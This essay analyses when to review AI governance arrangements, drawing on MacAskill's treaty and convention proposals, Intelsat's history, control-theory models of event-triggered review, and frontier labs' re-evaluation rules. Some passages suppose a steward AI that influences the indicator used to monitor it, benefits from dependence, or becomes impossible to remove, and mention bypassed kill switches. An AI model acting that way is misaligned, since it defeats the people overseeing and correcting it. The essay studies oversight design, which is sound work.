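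A review five years after AGI might also come too late for the members to decide freely. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers what would follow if AGI led quickly to superintelligence. The first project to build it might automate nearly all of the economy, disarm other military powers and become a world government in practice. It could still hand power back, but only if it chose to. Under the draft treaty, the smaller members could be negotiating in 2035 with a project that no longer needed their consent. The kill switches would help them only if nobody had disabled or bypassed them.

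"Not more than five years" allows the members to finish sooner, but the side that does better under the interim terms has no reason to hurry.

### Why MacAskill and Hadshar want interim terms

One reason for interim terms is that people don't yet know enough to write good permanent ones. *AGI and World Government* argues that designing a good world government for the time after AGI is very hard, and that people will do it much better after more thought and with AI's help. A permanent settlement made before then would lock in the mistakes of the least informed negotiators.

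The other reason is speed, and it comes from the history of Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global communications satellite network. Congress committed the United States to such a network in August 1962, and governments signed Intelsat's interim agreements in August 1964. Forethought's history attributes this pace partly to the small number of negotiating parties and partly to their ability to leave their hardest disagreements for later. The United States began with 60.1% of the votes, and the rules prevented its share from falling below 50.5%. COMSAT, a private company the US government had set up for the purpose, managed the system. In return, the Europeans got a promise of renegotiation.

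The *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (Her Majesty's Stationery Office, 1966) contains that promise, and its timing rule closely resembles MacAskill's. Intelsat's governing committee had to report on definitive arrangements within a year of the global system becoming operational, or by 1 January 1969 if that came first. The US government then had to call a conference within three months. The parties were to aim to have definitive arrangements in force by 1 January 1970.

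The 1964 agreement set a goal of basic global coverage in late 1967, but Intelsat did not achieve it until 1969. If coverage is taken as the start of operation, a deadline tied only to that event would have let the committee wait until 1970 to report. Because there was also a final date, it had to report in December 1968, and the conference opened on 24 February 1969.

The negotiators then finished three years later than planned. A preparatory committee spent 1969 narrowing down the rival proposals. A second conference met in early 1970, Japan and Australia offered a compromise, and a working group spent the rest of that year turning it into a draft. Governments agreed on the text in May 1971 and opened it for signature in August. Two-thirds of the members had signed by December 1972, and the definitive agreements came into force in February 1973.

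Intelsat's members met the deadlines for steps that one body could take alone, such as writing a report or calling a conference, but missed the one that required all of them to agree. The only deadline in MacAskill's draft also requires all parties to agree. Adding deadlines for a report and a conference would be easy and would at least get the talks started. But if the talks took as long as Intelsat's did, four years from the first conference to entry into force, they would have to begin within a year of AGI to meet the five-year limit. If AGI came in 2042, talks of that length could not finish by 2045.

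### Who gained from the delay

The interim agreement was to remain in effect until definitive arrangements replaced it, so missing the 1970 target gave the United States three more years on favourable terms. MacAskill and Hadshar write that US negotiators had wanted the interim period to last as long as possible, to make the most of a technological monopoly they expected to lose. The definitive agreements capped the US share of the vote at 40% and transferred management from COMSAT to Intelsat, although COMSAT stayed on until 1979.

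The interim years also let the United States influence decisions that would be hard to undo. It wanted geostationary satellites, which stay above one point on the equator and work with simple ground stations, because they would serve poorer countries as well as the busy Atlantic route. The telephone company AT&T had been developing a medium-altitude system. Intelsat's network already covered the world by the time the definitive agreements came into force, so the members could redistribute the votes but were unlikely to rebuild the network.

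None of this shows that the United States deliberately dragged out the talks. It called the first conference on time, and a negotiation with so many parties and proposals might have overrun anyway.

The Europeans, who had fewer votes, also gained from waiting. In 1964 they could not have built a rival system and had little to bargain with. Postponement helps whichever side is getting stronger, and both sides expected the American lead to shrink.

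With AI, American dominance could instead grow over time. MacAskill and Hadshar acknowledge that the United States may then be less willing to trade later influence for early control. A steward would raise a more severe version of this problem. As people handed it more work, they would depend on it more and understand its work less. It would benefit from the interim terms while they lasted and be in a stronger position when they ended. People can use interim terms to learn how to write better ones, but they must still be able to impose the better terms when the interim ones end.

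### The intelligence explosion convention

MacAskill's other proposal would put the decision earlier. *Idea* (MacAskill, 2026), a 4 February post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests a convention that would begin when AI reached a threshold marking the start of an intelligence explosion. The threshold should come before AI takeover becomes a serious risk, and before one country becomes so powerful that the others cannot put pressure on it. But it should be late enough for politicians to see that an explosion may be very near, and for AI to be a real help in their deliberations.

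The guidelines would be a set of measures, possibly including AI benchmarks, AI investment and macroeconomic indicators. A panel of leading experts would make the final decision. MacAskill does not give levels for any of the measures or say who would appoint the panel.

In the plan MacAskill wrote for Forethought, the United States commits in advance to pause frontier AI development for one month once the threshold is reached, and hosts the convention during that month. Other countries may send delegates if they verifiably pause too and refrain from aggression such as stealing model weights. He expects the United States would probably still have the final say, to make the plan politically feasible. The delegates would draft treaties on subjects including further AI development, space resources, new weapons, the rights of digital beings, and the protection of democracy once machines can replace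 soldiers and police.

The pause makes up for some of the convention's lead time, because the most capable systems would not advance while the delegates met. Companies could still find new uses for the models they already had. A steward's mandate could include a similar freeze on upgrades and new powers during a review. Switching the steward off for a month would be much harder if people relied on it for essential services.

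A month is very little time for the convention, given that Intelsat's members needed four years to agree on one organisation. MacAskill replies that most of the work of drafting a new country's constitution often happens well before the constitutional convention, and that a planned convention would give think tanks a reason to prepare. Delegates could also extend the convention, but each extension would reduce the top country's lead, and he concedes that the plan might fail if that lead were only a few months.

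MacAskill also considers other objections. If AI took off within days or weeks, the explosion might be well under way before anyone convened, while ordinary politics could cope with a takeoff that lasted years. He thinks a takeoff over months or a few years is most likely, and suggests guarding against a faster one by having the pause begin the moment AI crosses the threshold. A harder objection is that the resulting treaties would lack force because the United States would soon have all the power. He replies that the United States might choose to honour them, and that negotiators could build in enforcement, for instance by moving further AI development into an international project. The first reply is only a hope, and the second depends on mechanisms that do not exist. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) accepts that it is unclear whether the enforcement and technical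 details would work.

MacAskill regards immediate regulation of all these issues as the most compelling alternative to the convention. He prefers the convention because negotiators would know more by then and have better AI to help them, and he expects planning for it to lead to more regulation beforehand. That expectation is plausible, but legislators could equally use a promised convention as an excuse to wait.

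The only commenter on the forum post asks what happens if no intelligence explosion comes. Everyone might wait for it while dangers from gradual progress accumulated. A final date would solve this problem, but of MacAskill's two proposals, only the treaty has one.

The commenter also worries that AI might meet a benchmark and trigger the convention when progress was not exploding. MacAskill sees no significant downside to holding it during a slow takeoff. The direct loss would be only a month, but he plans for only one convention, and governments that had just attended one because of a false alarm would be reluctant to attend another. Calling a review of a steward too early would do less harm if the reviews recurred.

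Finally, the commenter suspects that some countries would promise generous concessions because they never expected to have to honor them. That could be an advantage. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that rivals can most easily agree to share power while neither knows who will win, since each would prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources to a 20% chance of all of it. But someone would still have to make the winner keep its promise.

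### Half of researchers' labour

The convention's threshold could be MacAskill and Moorhouse's earlier trigger point, the automation of half the labour of machine-learning researchers. They feared that gradual advances would never prompt agreement. According to the convention post, a threshold turns a gradual process into a sudden step, which makes it easier for politicians to act and for civil society to rally.

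MacAskill offers no evidence for this in either place. The history of American emergency powers provides a little, because Congress ignored the six-monthly schedule for reviewing them for decades and then acted over the border wall. But the wall was a contested decision that anyone could see, and an announcement that a percentage had passed 50 might get much less attention.

Simple arithmetic supports the choice of one half. If AI does a share s of the research work almost instantly and people do the rest at their old speed, research can run at most 1/(1 − s) times as fast as before.

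| Share of research work automated | Greatest possible speed-up |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times |
| 60% | 2.5 times |
| 90% | 10 times |
| 99% | 100 times |

At 50%, most of the possible acceleration is still to come, which fits MacAskill's wish for an early threshold. A short dispute would also do limited harm. If the experts argued until the true share was 60%, the greatest possible speed-up would have risen only from twofold to 2.5-fold, though by 90% it would be tenfold. The formula is crude because it leaves out the computing power that experiments need and assumes that the mix of tasks stays the same.

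In reality, the mix of tasks would change. Researchers who handed their coding to AI would spend the time on other things, and an auditor would have to decide whether to measure AI's share of the old tasks or the new ones. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) avoids this difficulty with a threshold that a laboratory crosses when giving up AI agents in its software research would reduce productivity more than laying off half its engineers and researchers. This measures what the agents contribute, however the tasks are divided. The threshold is also slightly lower than a loss of half the output. In the growth model that MacAskill and Moorhouse use, where research effort has an exponent of 0.75, losing half the effort reduces progress by about 40%.

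No laboratory would run either experiment, so the answer would have to be an estimate, probably from the laboratory itself. Clymer and colleagues suggest tracking how much code the agents write, whether they can finish tasks that take researchers weeks, and how useful the technical staff find them. They describe their thresholds as "communication tools, not triggers for action". They urge action now partly because most safety practices need more than two years of preparation. A convention called at the threshold would be too late to begin that work.

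### Who declares the event

Deciding whether AI has reached AGI, or whether an intelligence explosion has begun, is a matter of judgement, and the people with the most at stake would contest the finding. Under the draft treaty, the finding can bring forward the deadline for replacing terms that give the United States a majority. Under the convention plan, the leading developers lose a month once the finding is made, so their rivals would want it made early. A company might tell investors that its system is AGI but deny this to the committee.

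MacAskill's draft would let the United States, an interested party, choose the expert committee that acts as judge. Appointing the committee is not on the draft's list of major decisions, so unless the members treated it as one, it would need only a simple majority, and the United States would have 52% of the vote. The United States could also block definitive arrangements if these counted as an amendment to the treaty, because amendments would need a two-thirds majority.

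Independent experts would still need information from the developers. Clymer and colleagues pointed out in 2025 that the US and British government institutes assessed AI models only before external release and had no way to track the systems that laboratories used in their own research. Those internal systems would show whether AI had automated half of the work. Most specialists who knew them first-hand would work for the companies that a pause would affect.

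A purely numerical trigger would remove the panel's discretion but also its ability to recognise a false alarm, so MacAskill's combination of measures and expert judgement is reasonable. However, a divided panel can fail to decide, and the convention plan then has no way to proceed.

Intelsat had a rule for deadlocks that could help. On important decisions, the United States needed the support of other members with at least 12.5% of the votes. For some of these decisions, including launches and major contracts, the requirement fell to 8.5% if the committee had not decided within 60 days. Canada, Australia and Japan held 8.5% between them, so the Europeans could delay these decisions but not block them forever.

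A panel of twelve could work in a similar way, needing nine votes to declare the event at first, seven after 60 days and five after 120. Alternatively, the panel could be required to certify each year that AI had not crossed the line, with a review if it could not agree. Both rules would cause some unnecessary reviews. An unnecessary declaration would lead to a month's pause under MacAskill's convention plan, while failing to declare the event in 2030 would delay the definitive arrangements by ten years under his treaty.

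A steward would probably know better than any human expert whether the event had happened. It would also be the subject of the review, so the panel could hear its evidence but should not give it a vote.

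## What reviewing on change gains over reviewing on schedule: a result from control theory

Goertzel, Congress and MacAskill set their dates and deadlines without calculating how much they would gain by timing reviews according to measured change. Control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with keeping machines and processes close to a target, has such a calculation for a simple case. In *Comparison of Periodic and Event Based Sampling for First-Order Stochastic Systems*, Åström and Bernhardsson (1999) compared a controller that acts at equal intervals with one that acts only when a quantity has moved a set distance from its target. With the same average number of corrections, the second controller leaves a third as much error as the first.

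In the model, the quantity drifts at random and each correction returns it to zero. The quantity can represent the gap between the world and what a mandate assumed about it, and a correction can represent a review that updates the mandate.

### The factor of three

The drift is Brownian motion, a continuous random movement in which up and down are always equally likely and past movement gives no clue to the next. With unit variance, the expected square of the gap grows by one each year after a reset. If resets happen every h years, it rises steadily from 0 to h, and its average is:

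(1/h) ∫₀ʰ t dt = h/2

Under the event rule, a reset happens when the gap reaches a or −a. The expected square of the gap grows by 1 each year, and the square is exactly a² at each reset, so the average time between resets is a² years.

Finding the mean squared gap takes one more step, which is to work out how much time the gap spends at each distance from zero. That share is largest at zero and falls in a straight line to nothing at the threshold, where every visit ends in a reset:

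f(x) = (a − |x|) / a²

Averaging x² over this distribution gives a²/6. The two rules have the same average frequency when h = a². The mean squared gap is then h/2 under the schedule and h/6 under the event rule.

Åström and Bernhardsson also give a larger ratio, 4.7, for a conventional scheduled controller, which holds its correcting signal steady between samples. Three is the like-for-like figure because both controllers in that comparison have the same instant reset.

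Suppose a parliament reviews a mandate every four years, which gives a mean squared gap of 2. If it instead held a review whenever the gap reached 2, reviews would still come every four years on average, but the mean squared gap would fall to 0.67. If it accepted a mean squared gap of 2, it could raise the threshold and hold a review only every twelve years on average.

The schedule does worse because many of its reviews come too early or too late. The gap would be less than 1 at about 38% of the four-yearly reviews, and already larger than 2 at another 32%. The event rule skips the early reviews and holds the late ones sooner, but its dates are hard to predict. The interval between reviews averages four years with a standard deviation of 3.3 years, and about one interval in seventeen lasts more than ten years.

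All of the advantage comes from uncertainty. If the gap grew at a constant, known rate, the trigger would fire at equal intervals and the two rules would be identical. A mandate's drafters do not know the rate. Speeding up the drift in the model shows how each rule copes:

| Pace of change, compared with today | Mean squared gap, review every four years | Mean squared gap, threshold of 2 | Average time between triggered reviews |
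|---|---|---|---|
| Same | 2 | 0.67 | 4 years |
| 3 times | 6 | 0.67 | 16 months |
| 10 times | 20 | 0.67 | 5 months |
| 24 times | 48 | 0.67 | 2 months |

A trigger keeps the gap constant by adding reviews, while a schedule lets the gap grow because the number of reviews is fixed.

### What the result assumes

The factor of three depends on ideal conditions:

- people have a true and continuous reading of the gap;
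- the reset is immediate;
- resets can occur as often as the trigger demands.

Åström and Bernhardsson found that checking at intervals works almost as well as reading continuously, provided the intervals are short compared with the average time between resets. Monthly figures would be good enough for a trigger that fires about every four years. Random errors in honestly reported figures also do little harm. Cervin and Johannesson (2008), in *Sporadic Control of Scalar Systems with Delay, Jitter and Measurement Noise*, added noise to the readings and had the controller filter it out by combining each reading with earlier ones. For a randomly drifting quantity, the event rule's advantage grew slightly.

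They also relaxed the second assumption. For such a quantity, a fixed delay between the decision and the reset adds the same amount to the mean squared gap under any rule. At today's pace, a three-month delay adds 0.25, raising the parliament's mean squared gap to 2.25 with the schedule and 0.92 with the trigger. The ratio falls from three to about two and a half. At 24 times the pace, the same delay adds 6, far more than the 0.67 the trigger would allow without a delay.

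Someone also has to announce that the indicator has reached the threshold, and the announcement may fail. Rabi and Johansson (2009), in *Scheduling packets for event-triggered control*, studied controllers whose messages sometimes get lost. After a loss, the next message goes out only when the quantity has moved by a further a in either direction. If a share p of messages disappears at random, the mean squared gap becomes:

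a² (1 + 5p) / (6 (1 − p))

Once p, the chance that a triggered message is lost, reaches 25%, a schedule that loses no messages does at least as well. A minister who ignored one threshold crossing in four would cancel the trigger's whole advantage, and one who chose which crossings to ignore could do more damage than random losses. But schedules fail too. Congress, for example, stopped holding its six-monthly reviews. If both rules lose the same share of messages, the trigger still does better. Rabi and Johansson suggest supplementing the triggers with occasional resets at fixed times, much as a mandate might have a final date.

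### An indicator that shows only part of the gap

Filtering removes random errors but not a steady bias. To illustrate with a calculation that is not from the control literature, suppose the indicator shows only a share s of the true gap. It then reaches the threshold a when the true gap is a/s, so the mean squared gap becomes a²/(6s²). The fixed schedule the drafters could have chosen instead, with h equal to a², has a mean squared gap of a²/2. The schedule is therefore better when s is below about 0.58 (1/√3).

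| Share of the gap shown | Average time between reviews | Mean squared gap |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4 years | 0.67 |
| 80% | 6.25 years | 1.04 |
| 58% | 12 years | 2 |
| 50% | 16 years | 2.67 |
| 25% | 64 years | 10.67 |

The four-year schedule has a mean squared gap of 2 throughout. The trigger does worse because reviews become much rarer than the drafters intended. If the drafters knew that the indicator showed half of the gap, they could halve the threshold and recover the full advantage, so the harm comes from not knowing about the bias. The comparison also slightly favors the schedule, because it assumes that reviewers who meet on a fixed date discover the whole gap. They may miss part of it if they rely on the same indicator.

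Requiring a review after eight years at the latest keeps the mean squared gap from exceeding 4, even if the indicator shows no change. If the indicator is accurate, this deadline sacrifices almost none of the benefit of reviewing on change, because the trigger fires first in about eight intervals out of nine.

An indicator can also measure one part of the gap accurately and miss another. Suppose the gap has two independent sides that drift equally fast, perhaps the steward's abilities and people's dependence on it, and the indicator measures only the abilities. A review corrects both. With a threshold of 2, the measured side has a mean squared gap of 0.67, but the unmeasured side has 3.33, because it drifts furthest when the indicator takes a long time to reach the threshold. The total is 4, the same as with the four-year schedule. With two unmeasured sides, the total is 7.33 with the trigger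 and 6 with the schedule. This too is an illustration, but it suggests that a trigger based on one narrow indicator needs a fairly early final date.

Measuring every side helps, but the gain can be small when there are many sides. *On Event-Based Sampling for LQG-Optimal Control* (Thelander Andrén, Bernhardsson and colleagues, 2017) derives the best possible trigger for a randomly drifting quantity with n sides. This trigger always outperforms the schedule, and with two or more sides it does so by a factor of at least 1 + 2/n and less than 3. If all sides matter and vary equally, the factor is 2 for two sides and 1.2 for ten. It approaches 3 when one side dominates.

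That trigger combines all the sides in a single test. Separate triggers can do worse than a schedule. *Time- versus event-triggered consensus of a single-integrator multi-agent system* (Meister, Aurzada and colleagues, 2023) proves this for a group of machines trying to stay in agreement. Each machine tracked only its own drift, and any one could reset the whole group. Beyond a certain number of machines, resetting at fixed intervals gave better agreement for the same average number of resets, even with no late or lost messages. A mandate with twenty separate thresholds, any of which forces a full review, has a similar structure. Drafters may do better to combine the indicators into one measure, although they would then have to agree on the weights.

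### When triggers fire faster than people can review

The third assumption, that resets can occur without limit, fails for machines as well as parliaments. In the extreme case, a trigger requires infinitely many resets in a finite time. Engineers call this Zeno behaviour, after the Greek philosopher who argued that a runner must cover infinitely many ever-shorter stretches to reach the finish. Nowzari, Garcia and Cortés (2017), in *Event-Triggered Communication and Control of Networked Systems for Multi-Agent Consensus*, give the example of intervals of 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. If the unit is a year, the second review comes three months after the first, the third comes 41 days after that, and infinitely many reviews fall due in under 20 months.

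Reviewers could create something similar by being too careful. Suppose they halve the threshold at each review because the previous gap alarmed them. Halving the threshold cuts the average interval to a quarter, so the intervals would average four years, one year, three months and so on. Infinitely many reviews would then fall due within an average of five years and four months.

A rule can avoid Zeno behaviour and still be unworkable. Nowzari and colleagues also consider intervals of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. Reviews spaced this way would never pile up at a single date, but the gaps between them would shrink towards zero. If the first interval were a year, the fifth and all later ones would be shorter than three months. The usual remedy is to set a minimum time between corrections. Johannesson, Henningsson and Cervin, in *Sporadic control of first-order linear stochastic systems*, found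 that an event rule with such a minimum can still produce smaller errors than a schedule, with fewer corrections.

At 24 times today's pace, the parliament's trigger fires every two months on average. If a review takes three months, there is an 80% chance that the gap will reach the threshold again before the review is over. If the parliament treated each trigger as a separate case, six reviews would fall due each year and it could finish only four. After five years, ten reviews would be waiting, which is two and a half years' work. *On the Optimal Sending Rate for Networked Control Systems* (Blind and Allgöwer) shows that a queue of this kind grows without limit, and so does the error.

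Their formula also shows how much spare capacity reviewers need. If triggers from many separate sources arrived at random every four months on average, the parliament could keep up in principle. But a review would finish about seven and a half months after its trigger, because triggers sometimes arrive in clusters.

A minimum interval of three months prevents the backlog by letting one review deal with every trigger since the last. But the parliament would still move from one review almost straight into the next, so in practice it would be reviewing quarterly. The mean squared gap would be about 9, of which 3 comes from the interval between reviews and 6 from the three-month delay before each review takes effect.

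Other responses would reduce the workload, the gap or both. The figures in this table are rough illustrations from the same random-drift model, at 24 times today's pace:

| Response | Reviews a year | Mean squared gap |
|---|---|---|
| Review without a break, three months each | 4 | 9 |
| Raise the threshold until triggers average one a year | 1 | 10 |
| Use AI to shorten the review to one month | 5 | 3 |
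| Freeze change during each three-month review | 2.4 | 2.7 |

Raising the threshold from 2 to about 4.9 leaves the gap only slightly larger than reviewing without a break would, and takes a quarter as many reviews. Starting more reviews achieves little when the delay accounts for most of the error. But the parliament would have to accept in advance that the gap will often be much larger than it originally thought tolerable.

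AI assistance reduces the delay itself, because reviewers could use it to read the steward's records, compare them with the mandate and draft amendments. The limit on research speed also applies here. If AI did two thirds of the work instantly, the review could run at most three times as fast, since people would still need a month for hearings, negotiations and votes. The AI assistants must be independent of the steward, as must the agency that measures the indicator.

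Freezing change, by contrast, stops the gap from growing while people deliberate. MacAskill's one-month pause for the intelligence explosion convention has the same purpose. In the example, change would run for two months and stop for three, so it would be frozen 60% of the time. Supporters of the steward would object to losing that much progress, and people who depended on new medicines might agree. A freeze also covers only what people control. They could withhold upgrades or new powers from the steward, but a foreign rival's research or a spreading disease would continue.

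A mandate could use all three measures. A coarser threshold and AI assistance make sense at any pace of change, but a freeze has serious enough drawbacks that it should be reserved for reviews triggered by a sudden jump.

### Letting each review set the next date

Continuous monitoring takes a lot of resources and is open to manipulation. Self-triggered control avoids it by having the controller calculate, at each correction, when to make the next one. *Asymptotic Behavior of Inter-Event Times in Planar Systems under Event-Triggered Control* (2022) describes a version in which engineers divide the system's possible states into a finite number of regions and give each a fixed waiting time. Corrections are never closer together than the shortest of these times, which rules out Zeno behaviour (infinitely many corrections in a finite period).

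A mandate could contain a similar table. It might require reviewers to meet again in four years if they found little change, or in six months if they found rapid change. The parliament would know each date in advance and could prepare for it, and nobody would need to watch an indicator between reviews.

In Åström and Bernhardsson's model, however, choosing the next date at each review would gain nothing over a fixed schedule. Every reset returns the gap to zero, and the gap's past movements don't help predict its future ones, so reviewers would choose the same interval every time. Choosing dates this way helps only if the pace of change persists, so that a fast year makes another fast year more likely. That seems plausible for technology, where one advance often speeds up the next.

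Even then, the rule responds one interval late. If the pace rose tenfold just after reviewers had set a date four years away, as much change would occur before they met again as 40 years would have brought at the old pace. An event trigger between the dates would catch such a jump. Engineers commonly combine triggers with a maximum interval, and *Stability Analysis of Infinite-dimensional Event-triggered and Self-triggered Control Systems with Lipschitz Perturbations* (2019) analyses a mechanism of this kind. For a steward, the date the reviewers set could serve as the latest date for the next review.

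Reviewers who get on well with the steward may be tempted to choose a distant date for the next review. The mandate should therefore cap the interval between reviews, and the steward should have no say in the date.

### Where the comparison with a steward fails

Åström and Bernhardsson (2002), in *Comparison of Riemann and Lebesgue sampling for first order stochastic systems*, claim the advantage only for "some simple systems". A steward's mandate is not one of them, partly because nobody can express the gap between a mandate and the world as a single number, or say how much it varies in a normal year. The parliament could not calculate that a threshold of 2 means a review every four years. It would have to guess, and learn from experience how often the threshold triggered a review.

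A review may also fail to close the gap, or may take years to close it, as Intelsat's renegotiation did. Reviewers may renew an outdated mandate because they cannot agree on a better one, or because they depend too heavily on the steward to risk a change. If reviews routinely fail to correct anything, their timing hardly matters.

The mean squared gap is a poor measure of harm when some harm is permanent. In the model, a reset wipes out the effects of every earlier error, but a steward that had drifted far enough from its mandate might no longer be removable. People would then care far more about the largest gap than about the average. This strengthens the case for a trigger with an accurate indicator, which stops the gap at the threshold, whereas about 5% of reviews held every four years would find a gap more than twice the threshold. It also makes a biased indicator more dangerous, because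 an indicator that shows only half the gap lets the gap grow to twice the intended limit.

Dependence on a steward might reinforce itself, since people who stop doing a task lose the skill to take it back. Åström and Bernhardsson studied gaps that tend to widen on their own and found that the event rule had a larger advantage for them, especially when resets were far apart. Their simplest model therefore probably understates the value of a trigger in this respect.

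It overstates that value by treating every review as equally good. A parliament can prepare for a known date by hiring staff, gathering evidence and clearing its timetable, but a trigger might fire a week before an election. Drafters could keep a small reviewing staff at work between reviews, but the model leaves out that expense.

Above all, a steward could influence both the gap and the indicator, whereas random drift does not depend on who is measuring it or when the next reset is due.

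## Compute multiples and months: how AI developers time their re-evaluations

In September 2023 Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, promised to test its models for dangerous abilities each time their effective compute grew fourfold, and every three months regardless. OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon adopted multiples of two and six, respectively. These rules are the closest existing parallels to an event-triggered review with a final date, but all three companies had dropped their multiples by the end of February 2026. Anthropic has published its reasons and a list of its own lapses.

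### Why developers re-test, and what effective compute measures

Test results for an AI model go out of date. The model's abilities grow during training, and its developer can improve it afterwards through fine-tuning (further training on selected material) or better tools. Thorough tests take specialists a lot of time, so nobody runs them continuously, and a team with a launch approaching has reasons to put them off. Developers can set a rule for when to test before that pressure arises.

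Ideally, developers would time re-evaluations by changes in a model's dangerous abilities, but they need the evaluations to measure those abilities. They therefore track training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, which they plan in advance and can check at any point. Compute alone understates progress because better algorithms get the same performance from less calculation.

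Effective compute corrects for this. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*, from May 2024, treats it as a single measure that combines model size, the amount of training data, algorithmic progress and compute. The measure relies on scaling laws, which are observed patterns in how performance improves as those inputs grow. Suppose a developer trains a new model with twice the compute of the last one, using methods that need half as much compute for the same result. Matching the new model with the old methods would have taken four times the original compute, so effective compute has grown fourfold. Google DeepMind estimated that a sixfold increase corresponds to a model roughly 2 to 2.5 times larger. That fits the common practice of increasing training data in proportion to model size, which makes compute grow with the square of model size, so six times the compute gives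 a model about 2.45 times larger.

Some improvements hardly show up in measures of compute. Fine-tuning and new tools can make a finished model much more useful with little extra compute, and a new model can outperform one trained with more compute, as GPT-5 apparently did. Anthropic and Google DeepMind added time limits to catch improvements made after the main training run.

### The rules and what replaced them

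The 2023 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) required an evaluation after every fourfold jump in effective compute, even during a training run. It also required one every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and tools. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a post on LessWrong, quotes the rule to compare it with the one that replaced it.

That successor, version 2 of October 2024, kept the multiple and doubled the time limit. It required a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of accumulated improvements from later training, according to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). The LessWrong post objected that Anthropic had promised only to check "routinely" whether it had passed either limit. If staff checked every two months, an assessment could start almost eight months after the last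 one. An Anthropic employee replied that they did not understand the objection, but a firm promise to assess at least every six months would have resolved it.

Version 3, which took effect on 24 February 2026, has no compute multiple. Instead, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months that describes its models' abilities, the ways they could cause catastrophic harm and the safeguards in place. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the blog ai.rud.is, dates the second report to 14 August, less than six months after version 3 took effect.

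Anthropic also has to publish an extra analysis when it releases a model that it judges significantly more capable than any it has already publicly analysed. For a model in internal use, it must do so within 30 days of determining that the model could pose significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research. If Anthropic takes longer to determine this, the deadline moves back. MacAskill's draft treaty avoids this problem by counting its five years from the arrival of AGI, regardless of when the committee recognises it.

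Under its first rule, Google DeepMind was "aiming to evaluate" its models at every sixfold increase in effective compute and for every three months of fine-tuning progress. Its *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0*, from February 2025, replaced both figures with regular testing of the most powerful models and testing of any model that showed signs of an exceptional increase in ability. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an article on a later revision, describes a new set of lower thresholds that prompt an assessment when a risk becomes significant but before it becomes critical.

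OpenAI had the lowest multiple. The beta version of its Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, called for evaluations whenever effective compute had more than doubled or a major algorithmic breakthrough had occurred, with no limit in months. Version 2, from April 2025, replaced the doubling threshold with a list of events, including the planned release of a frontier model, a substantial advance in an AI agent even if only OpenAI's staff use it, and a significant change in how people can use an existing model. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, includes Version 2 among its twelve policies.

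| Policy | Compute multiple | Time limit | What replaced it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | 4 | 3 months | Version 2, October 2024 |
| OpenAI, December 2023 | 2 | None | Version 2, April 2025 |
| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | 6 | 3 months of fine-tuning progress | Version 2.0, February 2025 |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | 4 | 6 months of later improvements | Version 3, February 2026 |
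| Anthropic, February 2026 | None | A report every 3 to 6 months | Still the rule in version 3.4, July 2026 |

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code of July 2025 that helps providers comply with the AI Act, uses both dates and events to time reviews. Providers of the most capable models agree to run lighter tests at trigger points they choose, defined by time, training compute, stage of development or breadth of access. They must update their report to the EU's AI Office when they have reasonable grounds to think their case for a model's safety no longer holds. For their most capable models on the market, they must also update it at least every six months, with exceptions such as a model that has not changed. If a provider's own change to a model prompts the update, the provider must complete the update before releasing the change, which gives it a reason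 to finish the review.

### From multiples to months

If effective compute grows at a steady rate, a multiple amounts to a fixed interval:

T = 12 × ln M / ln (C × A)

The number of months between tests depends on the multiple of effective compute that triggers one, and on how fast training compute grows and algorithms improve. If training compute grows fivefold a year and algorithms improve threefold, effective compute grows fifteenfold a year, and a fourfold threshold triggers a test about every six months. Without any gain from algorithms, it triggers one about every ten months.

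| Yearly gain from algorithms | Yearly growth in effective compute | Twofold trigger | Fourfold trigger | Sixfold trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 times | 5.2 months | 10.3 months | 13.4 months |
| 2 times | 10 times | 3.6 months | 7.2 months | 9.3 months |
| 3 times | 15 times | 3.1 months | 6.1 months | 7.9 months |
| 5 times | 25 times | 2.6 months | 5.2 months | 6.7 months |
| 10 times | 50 times | 2.1 months | 4.3 months | 5.5 months |

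Estimates of the gain from algorithms are disputed. Researchers compare how much computation old and new methods need to reach the same performance, and the result depends on which performance they choose and how large the models are. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the cost of running a model of given ability falls tenfold each year, and someone who used that related figure instead would get the result in the last row. Two honest auditors could therefore date the same fourfold increase months apart.

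Under Anthropic's 2023 policy, the three-month limit comes before the fourfold trigger in every row, so if compute had grown smoothly, the limit would have set the date of every test. The six-month limit, in place from 2024, almost exactly matches the trigger's interval in the threefold row. But compute does not grow smoothly. A developer might train its next model with ten times as much compute as the last, and the fourfold trigger would then require a test partway through the run, perhaps weeks before the next scheduled date. As in Åström and Bernhardsson's model, the trigger is valuable when the pace is uneven.

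### Three days late

When Anthropic adopted version 2, it reviewed its compliance with the first policy. Its most recent evaluations had finished three days after the three-month limit, according to its policy page (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic explained that the extra time had let its teams get more out of the models during testing, and it extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. According to the changelog, the three-month schedule had forced teams to prioritize frequent evaluations over more comprehensive tests and better methods.

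Three days matter little, since effective compute that grows fifteenfold a year rises by about 2% in that time. The longer interval matters more because, at the same rate, effective compute almost doubles in three months and grows 3.9-fold in six. Anthropic's explanation is plausible, and it gives some evidence that reviewers who meet too often do shallower work. But Anthropic extended the deadline after missing it, and no outside body had to agree.

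The self-review also found that some tests had lacked basic methods for bringing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Anthropic considered the risk of a substantial underestimate low. In the comments on *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a member of its Alignment Stress-Testing team wrote that there had been "significant under-elicitation", but that the models were so far from the thresholds that better methods were unlikely to have shown them crossing. If the models had been closer, Anthropic could have tested on time and still missed that one had crossed a threshold.

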